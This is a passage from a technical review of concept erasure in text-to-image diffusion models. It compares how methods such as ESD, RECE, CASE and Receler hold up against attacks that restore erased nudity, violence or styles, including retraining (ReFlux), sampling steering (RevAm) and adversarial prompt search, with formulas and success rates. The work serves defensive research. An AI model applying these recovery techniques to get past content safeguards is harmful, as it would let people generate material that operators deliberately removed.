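Even without an attack, ESD left a third to a half of the nudity that the unedited Flux produced, and Ablating Concepts left almost three quarters. EAP, which aims to limit side effects on other concepts, removed none. The unedited model's rate for violence was 65.5%, and ESD and Ablating Concepts lowered it only to between 54.9% and 64.7%. Both teams left out UCE because its edits severely distorted Flux's images, although *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* treats it as a baseline that carries over to other architectures.

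Erasing a style worked better. Without an attack, a classifier ranked Van Gogh first for none of the images from ESD or EraseAnything, and for 2% of those from Ablating Concepts. The table of style results has no score for the unedited model, so these low rates may be partly because Flux rarely produces images that the classifier recognises as Van Gogh, even before erasure.

The two ESD rows can't show which layers are better to erase in, because guidance strength changes along with the layers. The supplement to *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2026) describes training "non-cross-attention and cross-attention parameters" with guidance 1 and 3, which most naturally means guidance 1 for the first set and guidance 3 for the second. The supplement also explains that Flux has no cross-attention module, but it doesn't define the two sets for Flux.

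Jiang and colleagues report in their supplement that they trained the query and key matrices for ESD and Ablating Concepts on Flux because training the value matrices was numerically unstable. With the value matrices fixed, the Flux version of Ablating Concepts can change how much attention a word gets but not what the word contributes to the image, which may account for some of its weakness.

In their tests of Flux, described earlier, Lee and colleagues ranked the methods in nearly the opposite order from Jiang and colleagues on Ring-A-Bell prompts. Ablating Concepts resisted these prompts best and ESD worst, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' tests the attacks succeeded more often against Ablating Concepts than against ESD. The two groups probably trained different weights under the same method names. They certainly used different prompts, since unedited Flux scored more than twice as high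 in Lee and colleagues' test.

This also weakens Jiang and colleagues' claim that Ring-A-Bell fails on Flux. They argue that T5 represents whole sentences instead of single words, and show that the words closest to Ring-A-Bell's nudity direction in T5 are unrelated to nudity. That explains why repeating the search with T5 works badly, but prompts found by other means can evidently still work.

### Attacks that retrain or steer Flux

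ReFlux changes the erased model's weights, which concept inversion does not allow. It trains a small adapter on the text-side query and key matrices, with an attention loss that raises the columns of $W$ for the concept's tokens. Two penalties keep the attention weights moderate and spread out. Without them, training diverges, because a softmax weight approaches one only as the underlying scores grow without limit. A separate loss, similar to ESD's with the sign reversed, trains the model to move towards the concept.

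ReFlux restored nudity on 72.5% to 99.1% of prompts. In a test with 50 erased celebrities, a recogniser identified 67.1% after training with the reversed ESD loss alone, 88.4% after adding the attention loss and 92.4% with the full method. These results show that restoring concepts takes little training, but they don't show that an attacker who can't change the weights would succeed. The attack also raised nudity scores on the unedited model from 44.0% to 100%, so it adds nudity beyond what the erasers had removed.

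RevAm leaves the weights unchanged and steers the sampling instead. At each step it changes the length of the predicted velocity $v$ by a factor $\rho$ and turns it by an angle $\phi$:

$$v' = \rho\,\|v\|\,\big(\cos\phi\;u + \sin\phi\;\hat w\big)$$

Here $u$ is the direction of $v$, and $\hat w$ is the part of the guidance direction, $v(x_t,c)-v(x_t,\varnothing)$, that is perpendicular to $u$. A small network sets $\rho$ and $\phi$ and learns from image models' scores of the finished pictures.

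RevAm can turn the velocity by a positive or negative angle, so it can turn it back towards a concept that ESD steers away from. This may explain why it worked against ESD. RevAm succeeded on 91.7% to 95.4% of nudity prompts against ESD and on 94.5% against Ablating Concepts, which shows that small changes to each denoising step can restore nudity without retraining.

The RevAm scores overstate what an ordinary attack would achieve. The search can generate up to 45 images per prompt and uses NudeNet as one of its reward models. Because the test also uses NudeNet as its classifier, the search can learn features that NudeNet flags whether or not they show nudity. According to the ReFlux supplement, UnlearnDiffAtk often produces distorted images on Flux that NudeNet still counts as nude, so its scores of 64% to 98% against erased models are also too high.

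Gao, Jiang and colleagues conclude that erasers on Flux redirect the image's path rather than remove knowledge. They compared the velocities of the original and erased models at three sampling steps. The cosine similarity, which is one when two velocities point the same way, ranged from 0.52 to 0.85 for ESD and from 0.85 to 0.99 for Ablating Concepts. But removing a concept would also change the velocities, so RevAm's success is stronger evidence that the erased models can still draw nudity.

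Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that all existing erasers on Flux work by suppressing attention to the concept's tokens. But their heatmaps cover only ESD, Ablating Concepts, EAP and EraseAnything, on one prompt. They omit ConceptPrune, which removes selected neurons and had the lowest scores of the seven erasers on nudity under both UnlearnDiffAtk and ReFlux. ConceptPrune may resist attacks better because it changes something other than attention, although it also left the least nudity before any attack.

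The ReFlux experiments also roughly show where concepts return in Flux. The team measured how much the attack raised average attention in each of the 19 dual-stream blocks, compared with a model edited by EraseAnything. The increase was largest in the first few blocks and the last one for nudity, largest in the middle and later blocks for Van Gogh, and fairly even across blocks for football. The team infers in the supplement that an eraser should act at several depths at once. But the attack trains attention in these same blocks, so the results show where ReFlux changed the model most easily, and the concept may be stored elsewhere.

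## Cross-attention edits that resist attack

Attackers have recovered erased concepts from UCE, ESD-x and Ablating Concepts, which all change cross-attention. Receler, RECE, CPE and CASE also work at cross-attention and leave the text encoder, self-attention and convolutions unchanged, but they resist at least some of the attacks. This suggests that the location of the edit alone does not explain the failures.

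| Eraser | What it changes | What it treats as the concept |
|---|---|---|
| UCE, for comparison | Cross-attention key and value matrices | The concept's name |
| RECE | The same matrices | The name, then vectors that still evoke the concept after each edit |
| CPE | Adds gated modules to the key and value projections | The name, plus learned vectors added to it |
| CASE | Key and value matrices in all 16 cross-attention layers | Activations recorded while the model draws the concept |
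| Receler | Adds a small module after each cross-attention layer | The name, plus learned vectors appended to it |

Receler is a borderline case because its modules correct the output of cross-attention, which mixes the prompt with the image, while the other three methods change only how the layer processes the prompt.

### Receler's training against learned prompts

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Receler*, argue that rewording the prompt can get around an edit to the keys and values alone. A model edited this way to erase "car" may still draw a jeep, because the edited layer doesn't treat a jeep as a car. They therefore keep the original weights unchanged and train added modules whose parameters total 0.37% of the U-Net's.

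The modules learn from the ESD loss and a penalty on changes to parts of the image that pay little attention to the concept's tokens. They also train against an attack that searches for soft prompts, which are learned vectors that need not match any words:

$$\min_{e_{\text{adv}}}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,[e_c;e_{\text{adv}}])-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,e_c)\,\big\|^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ is the model with the added modules, $e_c$ is the embedding of the concept's name and $e_{\text{adv}}$ is the soft prompt appended to it. The loss is low when the erased model predicts what the original would have predicted for the name. Training alternates between improving the soft prompt and updating the modules to erase what the prompt recovers. AdvUnlearn later applied much the same idea to the text encoder.

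An ablation on the ten CIFAR-10 object classes separates the effect of the edit's location from that of the training. ChatGPT wrote 50 reworded prompts per class, many of which did not name the object, and a detector checked the images. The unedited model generated the requested object 87.9% of the time.

| Version | Erased object still drawn | Other objects still drawn |
|---|---|---|
| ESD loss, all of the model's weights | 39.4% | 75.2% |
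| ESD loss, added modules only | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| Modules with the regional penalty | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Modules with soft prompts | 20.9% | 76.2% |
| Modules with both | 17.6% | 82.1% |

Editing the added modules instead of the whole model reduced how often the erased object appeared by 4.5 points. Improving the training of those modules reduced it by another 17.3 points. These tests used reworded prompts, which are milder than an attack, but the comparison is useful because few experiments vary the edit's location and the training separately.

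Huang and colleagues also tested the finished eraser against P4D and Ring-A-Bell. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Concept | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | CIFAR-10 objects | 48.1% | 53.8% | 13.7% |
| P4D | Nudity | 54.3% | 51.9% | 31.2% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Violence | 86.0% | 76.8% | 59.2% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Nudity | 55.8% | 49.5% | 1.1% |

ESD's Ring-A-Bell scores match the union scores in the original Ring-A-Bell paper, so the test probably allowed three attempts per prompt. If so, Receler's 1.1% means the attack worked on one of 95 nudity prompts. The attack still worked on most of the violence prompts.

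### RECE's search for vectors that still work

RECE starts from a UCE edit and repeats it. Gong, Chen and colleagues, in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, look for a vector $c'$ that produces the same keys and values in the edited layers as the concept's vector $c$ produced in the original ones:

$$\min_{c'}\sum_i\big\|W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\big\|^2+\lambda\|c'\|^2$$

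The sum covers all the key and value matrices. The problem has an exact solution, so the search needs no training:

$$c'=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c$$

A UCE model with nudity erased drew nudity again when given this vector. RECE then erases $c'$ with the UCE formula and searches for a new one, repeating both steps for five rounds on nudity and ten on styles. The whole process takes about three seconds. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps $c'$ short, because erasing a $c'$ found without it badly damaged images of unrelated things.

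The algebra explains why the search keeps finding something. The UCE solution amounts to $W^{\text{new}}=W^{\text{old}}A$, where $A$ is one fixed matrix built from the erased, replacement and preserved vectors. The version that RECE uses also penalises changes to the weights, and with that penalty $A$ has an inverse except in special cases. The vector $A^{-1}c$ then gives exactly the old keys and values:

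$$W^{\text{new}}A^{-1}c=W^{\text{old}}c$$

Further rounds multiply $A$ by more matrices of the same kind, so they move the matching vector without removing it. An attacker who can insert vectors directly into cross-attention could therefore undo the erasure. RECE's protection depends on whether a prompt can make the text encoder produce the matching vector.

The tests by Lu and colleagues on erased objects fit this account. RECE resisted UnlearnDiffAtk, which is limited to real tokens, far better than UCE did. But Textual Inversion, which can use any word embedding, still succeeded against RECE on more than half of the images.

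On ordinary prompts, RECE removes nudity better than some erasers that change far more of the network. Across the 4,703 I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 646 exposed body parts in the unedited model's images, 186 after UCE, 121 after ESD-u, 95 after the full U-Net version of Ablating Concepts and 66 after RECE.

### CPE's gates and the problem of selectivity

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, start from the harm that cross-attention edits do to other concepts. Suppose an edit changes a key or value matrix by $\Delta W$, and the token vectors $E$ of other concepts follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions with weights $\pi_r$, means $\mu_r$ and variances $\sigma_r^2$. The expected change in the matrix's output for those concepts is then

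$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W E\|^2=\|\Delta W\|^2\sum_r\pi_r\sigma_r^2+\sum_r\pi_r\|\Delta W\mu_r\|^2$$

The first term grows with the size of the edit, whatever its direction, so erasing one concept more strongly tends to disturb the others. The theorem linking this quantity to the whole layer's output gives only an upper limit, so damage is a risk but isn't proven to occur.

CPE avoids a uniform change by adding a correction to the output of the unchanged projection:

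$$R(E)=U_4^{\top}U_3\,E\,f(E)$$

$U_3$ and $U_4$ are small learned matrices, and $f(E)$ is an attention gate that should open for prompts containing the erased concept and stay nearly closed for others. For example, it has to respond differently to "Bill Clinton" and "Bill Murray", although the names share a token.

A selective gate creates a new weakness, because it may stay closed when an unfamiliar input evokes the concept. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that training on a limited number of examples could leave CPE open to prompt attacks. They therefore learn several sets of vectors $E_{\text{adv}}$ that defeat the gate:

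$$\min_{E_{\text{adv}}}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,W(E+E_{\text{adv}})+R(E+E_{\text{adv}})-WE\,\big\|$$

CPE then retrains the gate to erase the concept for these vectors too, and repeats the two steps. As in RECE, the vectors are chosen to reproduce the keys and values that the original layer gave for the concept, but CPE finds them by gradient descent and learns several at a time.

The paper reports that CPE outperformed earlier erasers on celebrities, styles and explicit content while resisting attack prompts. Neither of the two 2026 comparisons below includes CPE, so it is a weaker counterexample than the others.

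### CASE and the removal of whole directions

A prompt's vectors are the same at every denoising step, but cross-attention activations also depend on the partly denoised image. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested whether these activations describe a concept better than the words do in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*.

They took six short phrases for each concept and built one set of directions from the text vectors and another from the activations. They trained the same simple classifier on each set and tested it on more natural prompts for the same concept. With six vectors in each set, the classifier recognised 12.0% of the new prompts when trained on the text directions and 64.3% when trained on the activation directions. Using 600 activation vectors raised the activation result only to 65.8%.

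CASE edits the model using these activations. It runs ten denoising steps from ten random starting latents for each phrase and averages each layer's activations over the image. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions that account for 95% of the variation. If $P_F$ projects onto these directions and $P_R$ onto the directions for concepts to keep, the edit is

$$W\leftarrow\big[I-P_F(I-P_R)\big]\,W$$

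for the key and value matrices. The calculation needs no gradient-based training. For nudity, the team used 50 I2P prompts and no concepts to keep, so the bracket reduces to $I-P_F$.

That matrix has no inverse, unlike the $A$ in UCE and RECE. No input vector, whether typed or learned, can make the edited matrices produce output along the removed directions. An attacker has to evoke nudity through the remaining directions.

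Moon and colleagues attacked nudity erasers for Stable Diffusion 1.5. MMA-Diffusion is another method that searches for adversarial prompts. The last row covers the probe from Lu and colleagues, which adds noise during sampling.

| Attack | ESD | UCE | Receler | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 24.9% | 42.7% | 20.7% | 2.7% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 95.8% | 99.2% | 93.2% | 34.7% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 62.0% | 94.0% | 56.0% | 4.0% |
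| Concept inversion | 64.1% | 51.4% | 59.2% | 23.2% |
| Added noise | 43.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 3.3% |

CASE and UCE edit the same kind of matrices, yet CASE had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of these four erasers in every row and UCE had the highest in three rows. Some of the tests were small. The percentages are consistent with 118 prompts for UnlearnDiffAtk, 50 for MMA-Diffusion and 30 for added noise, where a single prompt would be 3.3%.

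CASE's advantage doesn't extend to every concept. Under Ring-A-Bell, CASE had an average ASR of 17.4% on three artists' styles, compared with 32.7% for UCE, 6.2% for ESD and 2.5% for Receler. On three cartoon characters, CASE had 11.4%, while the other three methods had about 1%. For these concepts, the edit also had to protect the directions of nine related concepts, and it leaves intact whatever the erased concept shares with them. This may explain why CASE resisted attack less here than on nudity.

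### Two tests that disagree about Receler

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* found Receler far more robust than ESD. Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 45.68% of images from ESD and 1.38% from Receler, and UnlearnDiffAtk had an attack success rate of 76.35% against ESD and 19.14% against Receler. In Moon and colleagues' test, however, UnlearnDiffAtk's results against the two methods differed by only about three prompts out of 118.

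The two groups used different versions of Stable Diffusion, and neither paper names the ESD variant. In the CASE experiments, five of the seven other erasers also had an ASR above 90%, so the test could hardly distinguish them. Those high ASRs don't explain the Ring-A-Bell results, where Receler scored 20.7% in one test and about 1% in the other two. The Receler models probably differed in how thoroughly they had erased nudity.

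Receler's low Ring-A-Bell score is a poor measure of how much nudity the model can still generate. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Receler produced nudity in 693 of 4,000 images (17.3%) from ordinary prompts, far more than the 1.38% under attack, so Ring-A-Bell's prompts evidently work badly on this model. The UnlearnDiffAtk score is more informative because that attack searches for prompts against the erased model.

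### Changing only the training noise

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* also shows how much an eraser can improve without any change to its loss. The usual tests are weak because they generate only one image per prompt, from a fixed random seed. The team took nudity prompts that had passed such a test and tried 20 other seeds. Nudity returned in 7% of the new images for ESD, 12% for Receler and 25% for UCE.

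The team attributes this to the way erasers draw starting noise during training. Only some starting points lead to the concept, so many updates use images that don't show it and teach the model little. Adaptive noise sampling draws 20 starting points at each step, generates an image from each and has a classifier score how strongly the concept appears. It then trains on the four highest-scoring images, weighted by

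$$w_i=\frac{a_i}{\hat Z+\gamma}$$

where $a_i$ is the classifier's score for image $i$, $\hat Z$ is the average score of the 20 images and $\gamma$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The next table gives the ASR for nudity with standard and adaptive sampling. EAP is the eraser that later did badly on Flux, and ACE is an eraser whose loss also covers the prediction for an empty prompt.

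| Eraser | Ring-A-Bell, standard | Ring-A-Bell, adaptive | UnlearnDiffAtk, standard | UnlearnDiffAtk, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 45.68% | 35.55% | 76.35% | 23.28% |
| EAP | 53.13% | 32.38% | 21.74% | 15.58% |
| Receler | 1.38% | 0.43% | 19.14% | 11.88% |
| ACE | 0.20% | 0.00% | 2.81% | 2.42% |

ESD's score under UnlearnDiffAtk fell by 53 points, although the team kept the same loss and other settings. The resulting score is close to the 21.13% that AdvUnlearn reached in a different experiment by editing the text encoder.

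The improvement is uneven, since Ring-A-Bell's success against the same ESD model fell by only 10 points. The paper also doesn't specify which classifier judged the attacks. If it was NudeNet, which guided the training, the model may partly have learned to avoid what NudeNet detects. Human ratings support the improvement on ordinary prompts, with nudity found in 480 of 2,000 images from standard ESD and 55 from the adaptive version. But another group should replicate the 53-point gain from one change in sampling before anyone relies heavily on it.

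### The cost in image quality

The three robust erasers with published scores changed general image quality only slightly when they erased nudity. Each pair of rows comes from a separate experiment. The FID in the RECE experiment measures distance from the unedited model's images, so the unedited model has no FID score there.

| Eraser tested | Measure | Unedited | ESD | UCE | Eraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
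| Receler | FID | 14.27 | 15.31 | 14.07 | 14.10 |
| Receler | CLIP score | 31.32 | 30.24 | 30.85 | 31.02 |
| RECE | FID | – | 3.73 | 1.82 | 2.82 |
| RECE | CLIP score | 31.33 | 30.45 | 31.26 | 30.95 |
| CASE | FID | 13.20 | 15.73 | 13.95 | 14.32 |
| CASE | Related concepts still drawn | 60.9% | 12.4% | 57.1% | 40.2% |

The loss is larger for concepts close to the erased one. On concepts related to nudity, CASE scored about a third lower than the unedited model, and Receler scored 32.7% in the same experiments. On characters related to an erased character, the unedited model scored 66.3%, CASE 59.8%, and Receler 15.2%.

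Adaptive sampling improved ESD's FID from 18.49 to 18.32 and its CLIP score from 0.2214 to 0.2230, but it worsened FID by 1.05 for EAP and 0.52 for ACE. It also increased ESD's training time from four and a half hours to seven and a half.

### Coverage and its limits

These results suggest that resistance to prompt attacks depends more on how many ways of evoking a concept an eraser handles than on whether it edits cross-attention or other layers. UCE and RECE change the same matrices, but UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded almost four times as often against UCE as against RECE. Moon and colleagues made a similar comparison without an attack. When they replaced CASE's activations with text vectors, the erased concepts appeared in 39.2% of images instead of 13.9%, while related concepts survived equally well.

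This explanation has limits when erased concepts are recovered without text. Lu and colleagues had erased models finish images that the original model had begun. RECE did only somewhat better than UCE and worse than ESD-u, and its extra coverage helped much less than it did against UnlearnDiffAtk. Weng and colleagues also recovered most erased objects from Receler by inverting images with an empty prompt, although part of what they recovered came from the inverted latents.

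Key and value matrices receive only the prompt's vectors, so searching over those vectors can't train them to respond to a concept that enters through the image. RECE, CPE and CASE all have this limit, however well they cover the prompt. The edit's location therefore still matters, because it determines which inputs an eraser can cover.

Receler doesn't have this limit because its modules receive image features. But every prompt in its erasing loss contains the concept's name, so the modules never learn to act when the prompt is empty. In the VisualErase experiments, training all of cross-attention with a loss that included noisy pictures of the concept paired with an empty prompt nearly stopped text-free recovery. Adding such a term to Receler's loss might also help, and would show whether its weakness comes from the training or from the location of the modules.

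CASE has not undergone an equivalent test. The added-noise probe keeps the text prompt, so the edited matrices continue to suppress nudity throughout sampling. Completion or inversion with an empty prompt would be a harder test. If the self-attention and convolution layers can still generate nudity, both methods should recover it more often than the 3.3% in the added-noise probe.

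## Whether robustness comes from damage to the model

If a model no longer generates anything recognisable, the classifier cannot detect the erased concept in its images, so the model's attack success rate (ASR) is 0% under every attack. A low ASR can therefore result from either a precise edit or severe damage to the model.

If damage explained all the differences in robustness, erasers that harmed the model equally would have about the same ASR, whichever component they changed. A correlation between damage and robustness is weaker evidence that damage causes the robustness, because a stronger edit may do more harm to everything else and also remove more of the concept, and the robustness could come from that removal.

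### An eraser without its preservation term

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, built an eraser called S-GRACE and then removed its parts one at a time. Like AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE trains the CLIP text encoder against attacks, but they measured that it takes 4 minutes, compared with 1,170 for AdvUnlearn. It is faster partly because each search for an adversarial embedding reuses a single noisy latent. This makes the search less precise, so S-GRACE compensates with a constraint, weighted by $\lambda$, that keeps the embedding close in meaning to the concept's name.

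The encoder is then trained with a loss of three terms:

$$\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\Big\{\big[1+\mathrm{sim}(T(c),T_\theta(a_i))\big]+\alpha\big[1-\mathrm{sim}(T(a_i),T_\theta(a_i))\big]\Big\}+\frac{\beta}{Q}\sum_{j=1}^{Q}\|T(b_j)-T_\theta(b_j)\|^2$$

$T$ is the original encoder, $T_\theta$ is the encoder being trained, and sim is cosine similarity. The first term pushes the adversarial embeddings $a_i$ away from the concept $c$. The $\alpha$ term limits how far their meaning moves, so that the concept turns into something similar. The $\beta$ term preserves the encodings of "anchor" prompts $b_j$, selected with GPT-4 as words that often appear alongside the concept.

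The table gives the results for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Version of S-GRACE | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100% | 14.05 | 31.34 |
| No guidance in the search ($\lambda=0$) | 73.94% | 13.36 | 31.23 |
| Guidance five times stronger | 37.32% | 11.98 | 30.97 |
| Anchors chosen by Llama 3 | 23.94% | 15.26 | 29.37 |
| Standard settings | 12.68% | 15.01 | 29.44 |
| Twice as many adversarial embeddings | 11.97% | 15.96 | 29.21 |
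| No preservation term ($\beta=0$) | 0% | 87.27 | 16.70 |
| No limit on the change of meaning ($\alpha=0$) | 0% | 91.12 | 16.04 |

The two versions with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) can't produce usable images, so damage alone is enough to produce a perfect score. Yin and colleagues call such a model "trivially robust".

The other versions are less extreme. Between the version without guidance and the standard one, ASR fell by 61 points and the CLIP score by 1.8, so most of the robustness came without a collapse. But the CLIP score fell almost every time ASR did, even though all the versions edit the same component. Even a working eraser seems to lose some quality as it becomes more robust.

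### ASR and FID side by side

The AdvUnlearn experiments allow the same check across different erasers. Zhang and colleagues attacked each model with UnlearnDiffAtk and measured FID on 10,000 ordinary captions. A dash means they did not test the method on that concept.

| Eraser | Church: ASR | Church: FID | Nudity: ASR | Nudity: FID | Van Gogh: ASR | Van Gogh: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
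| Unedited model | 100% | 16.70 | 100% | 16.70 | 100% | 16.70 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 96% | 16.49 | 97.89% | 16.86 | 52% | 16.59 |
| SPM | 94% | 16.76 | 91.55% | 17.48 | 88% | 16.65 |
| UCE | – | – | 79.58% | 17.10 | 96% | 16.31 |
| Ablating Concepts | – | – | – | – | 72% | 17.50 |
| SalUn | 62% | 17.38 | 11.27% | 33.62 | – | – |
| ESD | 60% | 20.95 | 73.24% | 18.18 | 36% | 18.71 |
| EraseDiff | 52% | 17.46 | 2.11% | 233.31 | – | – |
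| ScissorHands | 6% | 68.02 | 7.04% | 128.53 | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 18.06 | 21.13% | 19.34 | 2% | 16.96 |

The more robust erasers appear to damage the model more. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings of the same items match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Between robustness and FID, it is 0.86 for the seven erasers tested on churches, 0.98 for the eight tested on nudity and 0.60 for the six tested on Van Gogh.

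When the erased concept is nudity, some methods' robustness clearly comes from damage to the model. EraseDiff and ScissorHands have the lowest attack success rates (ASRs), but their images look alike whatever the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues left both out of their main comparison for this reason. SalUn's ASR is ten points lower than AdvUnlearn's, but its FID is much worse.

For church, by contrast, ScissorHands and AdvUnlearn both have an ASR of 6%, but ScissorHands raised FID by 51 points and AdvUnlearn by 1.4. Five of the seven erasers have FIDs within 1.6 points of each other, yet their ASRs range from 6% to 96%. A rank correlation doesn't show how close these FIDs are, because it treats an increase from 16.49 to 16.76 the same as one from 20.95 to 68.02.

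AdvUnlearn is also the only eraser in the table that changes the text encoder, and it is the main exception to the pattern. Without it, the correlation for churches rises to 0.94. Zhang and colleagues tested the same seven methods on three more objects, and excluding AdvUnlearn raises the correlation from 0.79 to 1.00 for garbage trucks, from 0.64 to 1.00 for parachutes and from 0.64 to 0.83 for tench. Among the erasers that change the denoiser, more robustness nearly always came with a worse FID.

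AdvUnlearn had a better ASR, FID and CLIP score than ESD for all four objects and for Van Gogh. On garbage trucks, for example, AdvUnlearn had an ASR of 8%, an FID of 17.92 and a CLIP score of 0.305, while ESD had 26%, 24.81 and 0.290. Damage, as measured by FID and CLIP score, therefore can't explain AdvUnlearn's greater robustness on those five concepts. The exception is nudity, where AdvUnlearn's FID and CLIP score were both worse than ESD's.

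### Erasers trained against attacks

Most of the erasers in that comparison did not use adversarial training. Yin and colleagues compared S-GRACE with several erasers that did use it, including R.A.C.E., which applies adversarial training to the denoiser. The table shows the nudity results under UnlearnDiffAtk. Yin and colleagues ran some of the attacks themselves and copied other attack success rates from earlier papers with matching settings.

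| Eraser | Component it changes | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoiser | 80.00% | 14.36 | 30.12 |
| RECE | Cross-attention | 65.49% | 14.45 | 30.95 |
| R.A.C.E. | Denoiser | 47.00% | 16.05 | 29.42 |
| Receler | Modules after cross-attention | 42.25% | 14.10 | 31.02 |
| STEREO | Denoiser | 30.99% | 15.70 | 30.23 |
| CPE | Cross-attention | 30.28% | 13.89 | 31.19 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 15.04 | 29.30 |
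| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 12.68% | 15.01 | 29.44 |

Here the rank correlation between robustness and FID is only 0.10. ESD is the least robust of the eight erasers and has a better FID than five of them, but CPE is far more robust than ESD and has the best FID. The correlation of 0.98 in the earlier nudity table therefore depends on which erasers Zhang and colleagues compared, especially the three that severely damaged the model.

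R.A.C.E., AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE have almost equal CLIP scores, so they allow a fair comparison of components. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE, which modify the text encoder, have ASRs 26 and 34 points lower than R.A.C.E.'s, and slightly better FIDs.

CPE complicates the case for editing the text encoder. It changes only cross-attention, and its CLIP score is within 0.15 of the unedited model's, whereas AdvUnlearn lost 2 points. CPE's attack success rate is 9 points higher than AdvUnlearn's, but someone who cares about both robustness and prompt alignment could reasonably prefer CPE.

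When the erased concept was Van Gogh's style, Receler, STEREO and S-GRACE all had an ASR of 0% on ordinary prompts and under three attacks. They were equally robust by this measure but damaged the model by different amounts, with FIDs of 15.07, 16.19 and 13.87. Damage also differed when the erased concept was a whole scene, Mickey Mouse in front of Cinderella's castle. R.A.C.E. and S-GRACE both reached an ASR of 0%, but R.A.C.E. lowered the CLIP score from 31.43 to 27.55, while S-GRACE lowered it only to 31.32.

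FID sometimes indicates damage to a model in one of these two groups of experiments but not in the other. Erasing churches with ESD raised FID by 4.25 in Zhang and colleagues' tests and lowered it by 0.83 in Yin and colleagues'. Yin and colleagues also list the same FID and the same CLIP score for erasing churches with ESD as for erasing tench with it, which suggests a copying error.

### Damage that FID doesn't register

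An edit can improve FID while making the model worse at following prompts. When Yin and colleagues put the S-GRACE encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5, DreamShaper and Protogen, FID improved by 1.4 to 2.2 points on all three models, but CLIP scores fell by 0.6 to 1.0.

Neither score reflects much of the harm to concepts close to the erased one. In Moon and colleagues' tests on nudity, ESD lost most of its ability to generate such concepts, but its FID rose only slightly. It was still among the least robust models, so this damage did not protect it.

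Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measured this kind of damage for thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, and used a CLIP classifier with 65 labels to identify what the images showed. "Neighbours" are concepts whose internal activations lie close to the target's, such as donkeys and ponies for horses. The table shows how often the model drew neighbours and unrelated objects correctly after erasure, as a percentage of the original model's rate, averaged over the five targets.

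| Eraser | What it changes | Target absent when named | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated objects preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Cross-attention | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| ESD | Cross-attention | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| TRUST | Selected neurons | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| EraseDiff | Denoiser | 79.4% | 73.4% | 95.8% |
| CPE | Cross-attention | 99.6% | 71.9% | 99.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder in its standard version | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
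| SalUn | Selected denoiser weights | 93.7% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
| RECE | Cross-attention | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | Denoiser | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

Every eraser did more harm to neighbours than to unrelated objects, and STEREO is the most striking case. When it erased an object, the model lost more than four fifths of its ability to draw that object's neighbours. In Yin and colleagues' tests, STEREO's FID was only 1.65 points worse than the unedited model's, which looks like mild damage, but the erased concept there was nudity.

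No method in Wang and colleagues' comparison both removed the target from more than 90% of images and preserved more than 80% of neighbouring concepts. Some methods that intervene only during sampling preserved the neighbours, but the model could still generate the target. SEOT, which adjusts the prompt's vectors, preserved 85.1% of neighbours, but the target still appeared in 24.5% of images from prompts that hinted at it without naming it, such as a description of a jockey at a racetrack.

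The choice of component doesn't predict these results well. RECE, CPE and UCE all edit cross-attention keys and values, but the share of neighbours they preserved ranged from 56.1% to 88.6%. CPE and AdvUnlearn edit different components, but their results are almost identical in all three columns.

### A proposed lower bound on the damage

Wang and colleagues argue that no eraser can avoid this trade-off, because related concepts overlap inside the model. They record the output of one cross-attention layer halfway through sampling, averaged over the image, and write it as $\Phi(p)$ for a prompt $p$. A concept's region $R_c$ contains the activations of all prompts whose images show that concept. They widen each region by a radius $\rho$ and define the overlap of the target $u$ with all other concepts as

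$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c^{(\rho)}\big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\big)}$$

$\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. Volumes in so many dimensions are impractical to compute, so the team estimated $\kappa$ from 50 prompts per concept. They counted how many of the target's activations were as close to a neighbouring concept's activation as the target's activations typically are to each other. The estimate was 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles.

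The theorem concerns an eraser under which no prompt produces the target with a probability above $\varepsilon$. Let $\gamma$ be an upper limit on how far the edit moves the activations of prompts about other concepts, on average. Then

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

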